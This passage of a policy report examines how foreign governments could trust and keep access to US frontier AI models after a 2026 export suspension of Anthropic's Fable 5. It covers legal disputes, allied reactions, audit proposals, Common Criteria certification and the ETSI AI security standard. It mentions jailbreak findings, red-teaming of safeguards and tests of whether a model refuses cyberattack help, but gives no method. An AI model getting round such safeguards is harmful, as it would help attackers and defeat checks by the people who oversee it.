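Agreed criteria alone would not have ended the June dispute. Amazon's jailbreak scores low for capability gain on Anthropic's account and high on Sacks's, so someone both sides trusted would have had to run the tests. Because the companies drafting the criteria also sell the models they would rate, a foreign government might want its own experts involved before it relied on the scores.

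### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about items that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person in the world.

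Both grounds require an export, and it is doubtful that there was one. When a doctor in Oslo sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its server and only the answer goes to Oslo. American law treats some disclosures within the United States as exports. A company in California that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer has legally exported it to the engineer's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code has probably not received a "release" of the technology.

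The department's own advisory opinions support that view. Mayer Brown cites three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

Someone who sends a model a huge number of questions can train a rival model on the answers, a process known as distillation. Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that access may therefore give away part of the technology, but finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

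Rozenshtein finds the government's legal position at least plausible, because an answer that helped someone carry out a cyberattack might itself count as controlled technology. That would justify controls on dangerous answers, but a ban on all answers would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones. The legal argument therefore depends on the same disputed facts as the security argument.

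No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Foreign buyers should assume that the department could use the same power again.

### Allied reactions and continuity of supply

Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to learn the lesson and diversify. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States held "a real 'kill-switch'" over essential technologies. A Dutch colleague, Bart Groothuis, called for European models and open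 weights. The Tom's Hardware article *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* collected these reactions and reported that American companies were also rushing to sign backup contracts for open-weight models from non-US suppliers.

Some of these politicians already wanted a national or European AI industry, and the shutdown gave them a good example to cite. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that the episode will encourage projects such as a planned "fully sovereign" British model, but says they are unlikely to bring real independence.

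Better testing would not have helped the hospitals. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release. Such tests can assure a buyer that the product is safe and secure, but not that it will still be available next month.

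The user of a hosted model needs a fallback, unlike a buyer with its own copy of the weights. A contract offers limited protection because a company cannot promise to disobey its own government. RUSI mentions that Microsoft promised European customers it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend service. That promise has some value, but Anthropic pulled its models within hours, less time than a lawsuit takes.

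A careful ministry would pay to have its fallback model tested in advance, as well as its main one. If a health ministry had commissioned a laboratory to test only Fable 5 for its hospitals, it could have switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 12 June, but the laboratory's findings would not have covered Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to check, before switching, whether their validation procedures or sector rules called for a new review.

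Supply of the two models remains conditional. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, the department kept the right to require a licence again "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Foreign customers are not party to the agreement and cannot enforce it.

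### Voluntary reviews and outside auditors

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed an executive order that relied on cooperation. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

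Since June, participation has not been entirely voluntary. Kessler warned at the July hearing that the bureau could restrict access to a model if its developer stayed outside the voluntary process, according to S&P Global.

The review gives a foreign buyer almost no evidence, because the benchmark is secret and covers only cyber capabilities. A White House official told Semafor that the framework for the reviews was ready by the 1 August deadline. But it was still confidential on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it.

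A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) criticises the order because the NSA both helps to set the benchmark and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The proposal would have federally funded research centres run the tests. Those centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they work for the US Defense Department, so a European ministry might not consider them much more independent than the NSA.

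The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, leaves most of the checking to the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, and to have an internal team check that their controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls, and a committee of each company's board will oversee the process. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

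The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published these:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The companies will hire auditors, but the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Kumari in *US AI accord*. The companies have promised to meet regularly to develop standards, but they could still have six different minimum standards by the end of January.

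Even if the auditors are independent enough to count as third parties, they will report to the board committee, so foreign customers will probably see only what the company chooses to release. Microsoft and IBM, which lead consortia in the American export programme, did not sign the accord. None of its four layers covers continuity of supply.

### Rasser's proposal for a statutory reviewer

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argued in July that the voluntary approach had already failed. Rasser proposes that Congress set up an AI security review agency, with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release, have a third party validate the results and put its findings in writing. For an acute threat, it could carry out an emergency review in 72 hours and issue a temporary order, which it would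 then have 30 days to justify in writing. A court could review the order, and the order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

The remedies would depend on the danger:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would patch the flaw and monitor use.
- For moderate help to attackers, it would have to accept conditions such as narrower access and more logging.
- For a high-risk capability with safeguards that people can bypass, the agency would restrict access temporarily and require a fix.
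- For an acute threat to national security, it would issue an emergency order and begin a classified review.

The invented printer finding would need only a patch. Amazon's finding would also need only a patch if Anthropic's description of it is correct, but it would require restrictions or an emergency order if Sacks's is correct. The agency would have 72 hours to make a first judgement. Rasser thinks this is feasible because staff would be checking one specific claim against results they already had from the pre-release review. That seems reasonable for a claim like Amazon's, since a first step would be to give other models the same tasks.

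A lack of money and staff is a bigger obstacle. According to Rasser, CAISI has roughly 30 employees and has received about $30 million since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

Rasser wants allied governments to begin by recognising one another's security evaluations, perhaps through the existing international network of AI institutes. Common test standards would come second, and aligned export controls much later. Rasser says the hardest question is why allies would join an American-led system at all, and concedes that they are looking for alternatives because American export decisions have become unpredictable. Rasser argues that a transparent process, open to challenge in court, would restore some confidence. Allies would also learn things about the American models they already depend on that they could not find out alone, and their companies would avoid a separate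 review in every country.

Companies would see real savings. What allies would learn depends on how much the agency shared. Rasser would require the agency to publish unclassified findings, but the details most important for security would probably stay classified.

Recognising foreign evaluations before agreeing on a common test is also awkward, because a government must accept a verdict without knowing whether it would have measured the same thing itself. Rasser says most allied institutes lack the access, computing power and cleared staff for such reviews, so at first they would mostly accept American results and offer few of their own. But common standards can take years to write, while developers release new models every few months. Governments could start by recognising narrow findings that another laboratory can repeat, such as whether a particular jailbreak still works after a patch.

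The proposal does less for continuity of supply. Britain's institute had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch, and British users lost the model anyway. Rasser's agency would have to give reasons and meet deadlines, which is a clear improvement on a private letter, but the plan gives allies no advance notice and no say in an emergency order. Unless Congress also limited the Commerce Department's existing powers, a future secretary could bypass the agency. Allies who mainly fear another cut-off would want protection in the statute, such as a rule that their hospitals and power companies keep access during a review.

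## Common Criteria: security certificates that allies accept from one another

Rasser wants allied governments to start by recognising one another's AI evaluations. Governments have done something similar for ordinary security products since the late 1990s. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), a laboratory in one member country tests a firewall, database or smart card, that country's certification body issues a certificate, and the other members accept it. The CCRA is probably the closest working precedent for what Scott and Pan propose. However, it covers only security, and its members have often disagreed about how far to trust one another's laboratories.

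### Three sets of criteria become one

The United States, Europe and Canada once had separate criteria for judging computer security, so a company selling in all three markets could face three evaluations of one product. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) explains that the Common Criteria combined the three sets, partly to avoid this repetition. ISO and IEC then adopted the Common Criteria as the international standard ISO/IEC 15408. The latest edition of its first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in May.

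The standard provides a vocabulary for writing security requirements and a method for checking them, and anyone may use it. The recognition arrangement is a separate agreement in which governments promise to accept certificates. Cyprus became its 36th member in August 2025, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. Some members run schemes that issue certificates (there were 18 such schemes in March 2023), and the others only accept them.

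Common Criteria's membership overlaps with that of Pax Silica. At least six of the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration issue Common Criteria certificates (the United States, Australia, India, Japan, Qatar and Singapore), and the United Kingdom accepts them. So their officials already have some experience relying on one another's tests.

### One database, from profile to certificate

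On 18 December 2025, Sweden's certification body certified Oracle AI Database 26ai, a product of the American company Oracle. The details are on sec-certs, a website that collects Common Criteria certificates.

The process usually starts with a protection profile, which lists the security requirements for a type of product without specifying how to meet them. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), a profile for web browsers requires secure handling of cookies and a "sandbox" that isolates the code that displays a web page from the rest of the computer. Oracle used a profile for database management systems.

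The developer then writes a security target, which applies the requirements to one product. It specifies the exact version, the threats the product should resist and the security functions the laboratory should examine.

Oracle sponsored an evaluation by Combitech, a private laboratory in Sweden. In such an evaluation, laboratory staff study the design documents, run tests and look for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The national certification body oversees the laboratory, reviews its findings and decides whether to issue a certificate. Because the developer normally pays the laboratory, much of the certification system's independence comes from this government review.

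A ministry in Japan can accept the Swedish certificate without repeating the evaluation. It can read the security target and the certification report, which are public, but normally not the laboratory's detailed evaluation report. It therefore learns what the laboratory examined, but has to trust the laboratory and the Swedish officials about the quality of the examination.

The certificate covers version 23.26.0 with the October 2025 security update, running on Oracle Linux 8. Oracle issues these updates every quarter, so a customer who installed the next one would no longer be running the certified version within weeks. The product's name could also mislead a buyer, because the profile is for databases in general and the certificate is no evidence that the AI features give sound answers.

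### What an assurance level means

The Common Criteria define seven evaluation assurance levels, or EALs. A higher level means that the laboratory examined more evidence in more depth. It does not mean that the product is more secure, as the software company Keyfactor notes in its documentation, *Common Criteria Evaluation*.

| Level | Official description | What other members recognise today |
|---|---|---|
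| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The full level, for any product |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The full level, for any product |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | The full level only under a jointly written profile, otherwise EAL2 |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The full level only under a jointly written profile, otherwise EAL2 |
| EAL5 to EAL7 | Designed and verified with increasingly formal methods | Nothing above the levels in the rows before |

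At EAL2 the laboratory sees an outline of the design and repeats some of the developer's tests. At EAL4 it also studies the detailed design and some of the source code. EAL7 requires a mathematical treatment of the design, which is practical only for small products.

Oracle's database is certified at "EAL2 + ALC_FLR.3". "ALC_FLR.3" means the laboratory also checked Oracle's procedures for receiving reports of security flaws and sending fixes to customers.

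### Why governments would not accept more

Members used to recognise certificates up to EAL4 whether or not the product followed a joint profile, as atsec (2012), a company that tests products under the Common Criteria, explained. Since the 2014 revision of the arrangement, they have fully recognised certificates above EAL2 only if the product meets a "collaborative" protection profile, and only up to EAL4. Governments, vendors and laboratories from several countries write these profiles together.

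The arrangement's management committee had agreed on this direction in Paris in September 2012. According to CCRA's *Vision Statement*, it wanted to make ordinary commercial products more secure without greatly affecting their price or delaying their release, and to get results that different laboratories could reproduce. All the members supported joint profiles, but two objected to the EAL2 limit for everything else, according to the meeting summary (CCRA 2012).

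Results are harder to compare at higher assurance levels. Two laboratories can easily agree on whether a database locks an account after five wrong passwords. The result of searching source code for hidden flaws depends much more on the searchers' skill, which a foreign government cannot judge from the certificate. In atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013), Helmut Kurth blamed the arrangement for never specifying the competence required of laboratories and national schemes, and for never supervising them closely enough to make their results comparable.

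Vendors had also learned to exploit the old rules. *EAL Certification is Dead*, a blog post by the vendor Forum Systems, describes how companies had only a narrow part of a product evaluated and then advertised the high assurance level without mentioning the scope. A buyer might have seen "EAL4" on a firewall without realising that the laboratory had not evaluated its remote administration feature. A fixed profile makes this harder, and the American scheme came to accept only products that strictly conform to an approved profile.

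Kurth doubted that joint profiles would work. A year after the Paris meeting, the arrangement's website listed 119 protection profiles, none of them collaborative. Kurth had spent 18 months helping to write a profile for operating systems. The participants agreed fairly easily on what such a system should do, but found it "hard to impossible" to agree on what evidence should count. When someone asked whether evaluators of open-source software could look at the source code, one national scheme first objected that this would destroy comparability.

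Kurth's employer sold evaluations, so it had a commercial interest in deep ones. The prediction of failure was also too pessimistic, because members have since published joint profiles for network devices, disk encryption, databases and other products. But the work is slow. The first joint database profile appeared in 2020, and a 2026 conference talk discussed updating it.

Formal recognition hasn't always spared companies a second evaluation. atsec (2013) complained that India required local laboratories to test operating systems and databases used in telecommunications products, even if a laboratory elsewhere had already tested them. One company quoted in atsec's *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* (2013) had its product evaluated in one place but still needed two certificates. ICCC's *Common Criteria Challenges in Mutual Recognition* (2026), a panel announcement for the International Common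 Criteria Conference in Rome, still asks whether the national schemes are "getting any closer" to true mutual recognition.

### The European Union's own scheme

The EU now has its own scheme, the EUCC, which uses the same standard. The EU adopted it in 2024, and certifiers have been able to issue certificates since February 2025, according to *EUCC*, a guide from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The older national schemes in EU countries had to stop issuing new certificates at the start of March 2026. The Swedish scheme certified Oracle's database less than three months before that deadline.

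The EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how thoroughly the laboratory looks for vulnerabilities. Accredited private companies may issue certificates, but for the high level they also need authorisation from a national authority. atsec has become a certifier as well as a tester. The first laboratories it approved include its sister companies in Sweden and Germany, according to atsec's *One year of EUCC*. Accreditation is supposed to protect impartiality in such cases, but a foreign buyer might still want to know that the tester and the certifier belong to the same group.

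The change in who can issue certificates has complicated recognition outside the EU, and allies that had used the same criteria for decades had to negotiate again. If a public body that already belonged to the international arrangement issues an EUCC certificate, other members accept it as before. If a private certifier issues it, a national authority must also oversee that particular certificate. ENISA describes this as a short-term solution and says the two systems do not yet have full mutual recognition.

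### What a certificate costs and what it is worth

Good public figures on cost are scarce. TrustAtlas' *Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408)*, an online guide with no named author, estimates that an evaluation costs $100,000 to more than $1 million and often takes 12 to 24 months. These figures are rough, but people inside the system also complain about the expense and delay. ICCC (2026), the programme of the Rome conference, advertises a workshop by saying that for many developers certification is "where good products go to slow down".

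Another old complaint is that low-level evaluations depend more on good documents than on resistance to attack. The National Cyber Security Partnership, an American industry group, wanted the US government to stop requiring EAL4 or higher for commercial products. Officials had said they asked for those levels to get an analysis of vulnerabilities. The group suggested requiring that analysis at lower levels instead, without the other work that EAL4 and above involve.

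Defenders reply that close examination makes a certificate worth having. NATO's guidance says that most other schemes concentrate on attacking a product from outside, while Common Criteria evaluators study how it is built. This may take longer, but NATO thinks it justifies more confidence in the result. NIAP (2023), the body that runs the American scheme, adds that government agencies can buy a certified product without each paying for its own tests. The American list contained more than 250 products in March 2025, according to *US NIAP Overview*, a set of slides by NIAP's director (Rolf, 2025).

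The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019, after its National Cyber Security Centre concluded that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security. The centre also cited weak demand from British buyers and developers. Britain still accepts other members' certificates, so it apparently still finds them useful. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends certified products, and its *Common Criteria* page says certification reduces the risk of compromise, but that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

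### Certifying a product that keeps changing

A certificate applies to a particular version of a product, and developers usually update their software often. Since 2019 the arrangement has archived certificates after five years unless someone extends them, but some schemes allow less time. According to sec-certs' *Common Criteria* listings, the American scheme issued a two-year certificate for a Juniper network switch in June 2026, and the French scheme issued a five-year certificate for identity-card software the same day.

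Even two years is a long time between security updates. A bank that runs a certified firewall may have to choose between installing an urgent fix and keeping the exact version the laboratory tested. Installing the fix is usually more sensible, but the bank then needs another reason to trust the new version.

Schemes therefore have a shorter procedure for modest changes. The developer explains what it changed and how this affects security, and the certifier decides whether to extend the certificate or require a new evaluation. Under the American scheme, the developer should also mark the changes in the security target, according to *Common Criteria Updates*, a summary by the consultancy Corsec.

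A newer approach is to evaluate the developer's process for making updates as well as the product. The Rome programme included a session by a German government certifier and a laboratory manager on using one such method, ISO 9569. The EUCC also requires monitoring and vulnerability handling for as long as a certificate is valid. These measures are useful, but they give the buyer a different kind of assurance, because a laboratory that approves an update process has not tested the updates that follow.

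Speed matters more now that attackers use AI. Two officials from Italy's cybersecurity agency warn in ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026) that attackers can find a flaw within minutes by comparing the old and corrected versions of a program. A customer would be exposed while waiting for a certifier to approve the correction.

### Could an AI model get a certificate?

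An AI supplier might replace its hosted model every six weeks. If an evaluation took a year, the supplier would have released eight newer versions before the certificate arrived. The procedure for modest changes would not help much, because it requires the developer to explain what a change does. Unlike a programmer who edits a login function, a supplier that retrains a model may change billions of weights at once and cannot say what each change does.

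The table shows four requirements from an invented protection profile for a hosted medical model.

| Requirement | How a laboratory could check it | After the supplier changes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Only named administrators can copy the weights | Study the access rules and try to copy the file from other accounts | The result stands if the access system is the same |
| The server loads only files the supplier has signed | Try to load an altered file | The result stands if the loading software is the same |
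| The model refuses to help with cyberattacks | Try many requests, including disguised ones | The laboratory has to test again |
| The model gives safe advice on drug doses | Ask a sample of medical questions and have doctors mark the answers | The laboratory has to test again |

The first two requirements resemble those in existing profiles, and the Common Criteria could probably handle them well. The other two concern behaviour that nobody can specify completely. A laboratory can report that the model answered 990 of 1,000 dosage questions safely, but it cannot list every question a doctor might ask. The people writing the profile would also have to agree on how many mistakes were acceptable, and Kurth's colleagues could not agree on evidence even for operating systems.

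Customers' own changes to a model also complicate certification. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI reports from an exercise on AI security that updates to a model can affect the versions customers have adapted. If a hospital had trained the supplier's model further on its own records, a certificate for the supplier's version would not cover the hospital's.

A downloaded model would be easier to certify, because the certificate could include the file's hash, but the problem of unspecified behaviour would remain.

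Several groups are trying to adapt the Common Criteria to AI. ANSSI set up a working group with French laboratories in 2025. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) says the group has developed general methods for evaluating products that contain AI models. The methods extend the Common Criteria and are not tied to any one use or assurance level. ANSSI now wants international approval for them.

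An AI protection profile also exists in some form. The French laboratory CLR Labs presented it in Rome on 1 October 2026, and ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) describes it as a modular profile for machine-learning systems in general. Its developers apply ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing to the parts specific to AI, instead of concentrating on attacks against the model itself. This approach fits the first half of the table much better than the second. The profile is also one laboratory's proposal, and it would need the backing of an international community before it could qualify for the wider recognition introduced in 2014.

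ISO and IEC have begun a related project, ISO/IEC 25959, on how to measure the skill and resources an attacker needs to defeat a deep-learning system. Such a measure could help laboratories in different countries give comparable ratings to the same kind of attack, such as planting false examples in a model's training data. The eight editors come from China, South Korea, Japan and the United States, so American and Chinese experts are already working on the same text. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) mentions a trial of the measure on a sample product only as a possible future project.

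For now, a ministry buying an AI service is more likely to find certificates for the operating system or the hardware that stores the encryption keys than for the model. A technical community within the arrangement has published guidance on evaluating products in the cloud, which could eventually help with hosted models.

### Checking the developer as well as the product

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, looked for ways to make AI developers protect their systems better. For RAND, an American research organisation, they examined seven US compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They found that a regime needs capable leadership, clear security requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. Regimes that were weak in any of these had more frequent security gaps.

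By that test, the Common Criteria are strong on requirements and verification but weaker on enforcement. A scheme can refuse or withdraw a certificate, but it cannot fine a developer or order it to repair a product. Refusal or withdrawal hurts a company only if its customers require a certificate.

Mitch and colleagues describe three possible regimes for AI. Congress could impose security standards on high-risk developers, the government could authorise developers whose products federal agencies want to buy, or the industry could run its own certification. The first would have the most force and cost companies the most. RAND expects the industry scheme to be more lenient, because strict rules would discourage companies from joining.

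The plan for federal purchasing most resembles the Common Criteria because it uses the government's power as a customer. But it would authorise developers and keep checking them through regular vulnerability scans, periodic audits by an outside assessor and mandatory incident reports. The government could suspend the authorisation if a developer's security deteriorated. The authorisation wouldn't expire with each new version, which suits companies that constantly update their models. RAND rates the plan medium for both security and likely compliance, partly because developers could avoid it by not selling to the government.

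RAND's proposals concern the security of developers and their systems, so they would help with the access controls in the invented profile but not with the drug doses. They are also designed for American agencies. If allies wanted to rely on them, the outside assessor's audit would have to meet the same standard in Japan as in the United States. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement have found that difficult even for products that don't change.

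## From a British code of practice to a European standard for AI security

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, adopted a security standard for AI in December 2025. The standard covers how developers work as well as what they release, so it avoids some of the trouble that the Common Criteria have with products that keep changing. Almost all of its text comes from a voluntary code that the British government published ten months earlier. Ten months is very fast for a standard, but the method for checking compliance has lagged behind.

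### Four documents in two years

The text began as advice from security agencies. On 27 November 2023 the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidelines for secure AI development, written with its American counterpart, CISA, and 21 other agencies and ministries. NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists endorsing agencies from 18 countries. Those countries include seven of the ten that signed the San Francisco Declaration three years later (all except India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates), so most of the signatories already had a common text on AI security. Contributors included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence*.

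The guidelines only suggested good practice. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built on them in a draft code of 12 principles and consulted on it from May to August 2024. DSIT received 123 responses. It planned to publish a voluntary code and then use it as the basis for a global standard at ETSI, and 80 per cent of those who answered the question about this plan supported it. DSIT published the final code on 31 January 2025.

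The UK's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) explains what changed after the consultation. Developers who hand over model components must now publish hashes of them, which the draft had only recommended. DSIT added a thirteenth principle on disposing of data and models. It also removed fixed time periods from the training requirements and cut detail on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), partly because no international framework for it had been agreed. The response says that continuous monitoring of infrastructure became mandatory, but the published code only recommends it.

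DSIT chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI's committee on securing AI adopted the British provisions almost word for word. ETSI published the resulting technical specification, TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, in April 2025. The committee added a few notes, for example on which of the text's roles can correspond to those in the European Union's AI Act.

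A technical specification needs only the approval of the committee that wrote it, while a European Standard must also pass a vote of national standards organisations. The vote on this standard ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. ETSI then published the text as EN 304 223, with the same title and provisions.

Outside its provisions, the specification listed 21 external documents as "necessary" for applying it, including papers by Google, OpenAI and Nvidia and a superseded draft from NIST. The European Standard treats such documents only as background reading, so a buyer can't assume that a conforming supplier has followed any of them.

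### Who has to do what

The 13 principles contain 72 provisions, grouped by the stages of an AI system's life. Of these, 49 contain at least one requirement, marked by "shall", and 23 contain only recommendations, marked by "should". The document is voluntary, so its requirements bind only suppliers that claim to conform or have agreed to in a contract.

| Stage | What the principles cover | Provisions | With a requirement |
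|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff training, threats, human oversight | 26 | 18 |
| Development | Access, suppliers, documentation, testing | 31 | 22 |
| Deployment | Information and support for users | 5 | 4 |
| Maintenance | Updates and monitoring | 8 | 3 |
| End of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 |

The requirements are weakest for maintenance, the stage when a hosted model changes. A developer "should" treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, but doesn't have to. A separate requirement to test every released model would probably apply to an entirely new model.

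The standard assigns most duties to three kinds of organisation. A Developer creates or adapts a model or system, a System Operator builds it into its own services, and a Data Custodian controls the data it uses. One company can hold several of these roles. End-users mostly receive information and protection.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) says that a company that sells models without helping to develop or deploy them is probably out of scope. If such a company sold an American export package, the buyer would have to look for commitments from the developers behind it.

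### Two provisions for a customer-service model

If an American supplier exports a customer-service model to a phone company in Poland, the supplier is the Developer, the phone company is the System Operator, and the phone company's callers are End-users. If the phone company trains the model further on its own call records, it becomes a Developer too.

Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires Developers to release hashes for model components that they make available to others. If the supplier delivers the weights in four files, it publishes a hash for each, and the phone company can refuse to install any file that doesn't match its hash. The company can check the files without access to the supplier's premises or records.

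That check is possible only because the phone company has the files. The provision helps buyers of hosted models least, although they are also the least able to inspect what they buy. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which gives examples for each provision, marks this one "Not applicable" to a chatbot built on another company's hosted model. It suggests that the provider of a hosted model keep hashes internally and share them in special cases, such as when a cloud company hosts the model as a reseller.

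Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to ensure that the models they release, whether hosted or downloaded, "have been tested as part of a security assessment process". It doesn't specify which attacks to try, what counts as a pass or who should do the testing. The guide suggests, only as examples, that the provider of a large model test for jailbreaks, leaks of memorised training data and attempts to copy the model by querying it.

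The standard recommends, but does not require, that testers be independent and that Developers share the findings with System Operators. The American supplier could have two employees attack the model for an afternoon and keep the results to itself. If it then told the phone company that it had met the requirement, the phone company would have little basis for disagreeing.

As a System Operator, the phone company must test a system before deploying it, "with support from Developers". It could use this duty as leverage by writing into the contract that this support includes the supplier's full test report.

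It should probably add a notice period as well. System Operators must tell End-users before updating a model, but the standard doesn't say how long before. The guide suggests at least a month's warning and a month to try the new version. The standard also doesn't require notice before a service ends, because its end-of-life principle deals with securely deleting and transferring data and models. A supplier could withdraw a model within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, and probably still conform.

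### Assessment and adoption

The European Standard refers assessors to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating AI systems against its provisions. That document was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British trade association techUK. The implementation guide doesn't cover how to verify conformity.

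A supplier can still hire an auditor, but without a common method, one auditor might accept the two employees' afternoon of testing while another insisted on a month of attacks by outside specialists. Both could report that the supplier had met provision 5.2.5-1, and a foreign buyer would not know how comparable the reports were.

ETSI has also published TS 104 008, a more general method for assessing AI systems automatically and continuously as they change. ETSI (2026) argues that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that developers keep updating and retraining. Continuous assessment is a sensible response to the problem of the six-week model. However, the method covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security, so it would probably need adapting before anyone could use it to check compliance with EN 304 223.

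Adoption has so far been mostly formal. National standards organisations had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse ETSI's standard as their own and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia's came out a week later. National adoption doesn't give the standard legal force. The Estonian catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation connected with it, and the AI Act has a separate programme of standards.

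At the start of 2026, the British government wanted more companies to adopt the standard voluntarily, and techUK expected the government to update its own code to match the standard. There is no clear sign yet of a law or government purchasing rule that requires the standard, or of an official certificate based on it. In the 2024 consultation, a few respondents asked for certification and for the government to promote the code through its own purchasing, while others wanted mandatory rules immediately. The government decided against mandatory rules for the time being and said it was still talking to certifiers.

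### How connected devices got there first

The British government had used this route before. In October 2018 it published a code of practice for consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras, speakers and toys. That code also had 13 points, and the first was that devices should not share a default password.

| Step | Connected devices | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| British code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
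| ETSI technical specification | TS 103 645, February 2019 | TS 104 223, April 2025 |
| European Standard | EN 303 645, June 2020 | EN 304 223, December 2025 |
| ETSI assessment method | TS 103 701, August 2021 | TS 104 216, in development in January 2026 |
| First recognition of labels across borders | Singapore and Finland, October 2021 | None yet |

Singapore launched a security label for connected devices in October 2020 and drew on EN 303 645 for its requirements. At the lower two of the label's four levels, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the requirements and supplies evidence. At the upper two, a laboratory also tests the product. Singapore and Finland agreed to recognise each other's labels in 2021, and Singapore made similar agreements with Germany in 2022 and later with South Korea.

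The shared standard made this much easier, because officials in each country were familiar with the provisions behind the other's label. But the governments also considered how thorough the product checks were. Singapore treats Germany's label, which rests mainly on the manufacturer's declaration, as equal to its own second level, and the Finnish label as equal to its third. Nobody had to accept a declaration in place of a laboratory test, the kind of mismatch that caused much trouble under the Common Criteria.

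The products were also fairly simple to check. A tester can buy a camera and find out in minutes whether it has the same password as every other unit. Another laboratory can buy the same model and repeat the test.

Governments could use the same kind of graded label for AI. The lowest level might require hashes for downloadable models and a public policy for reporting security flaws, both of which a buyer can check. A higher level might require a laboratory to attack the model using an agreed method. Singapore launched its device label almost a year before ETSI published an assessment method, so a government wouldn't strictly have to wait for TS 104 216. A hosted model would be harder to label than a camera, because the supplier can change it after the test.

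Part of the device code became law in Britain. Since April 2024, manufacturers have had to avoid universal default passwords, provide a way to report security flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. Those duties took effect five and a half years after the code was published, so EN 304 223's lack of legal force after one year is weak evidence that it will stay voluntary.

### What the speed cost

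The AI text went from British code to European Standard in ten months, half the time the device text took. That also looks quick compared with the work of Helmut Kurth's Common Criteria group, but that group got stuck on what evidence should count, a question EN 304 223 mostly avoids. DSIT deliberately kept the code general, and whoever writes the assessment method will now have to settle that difficult question.

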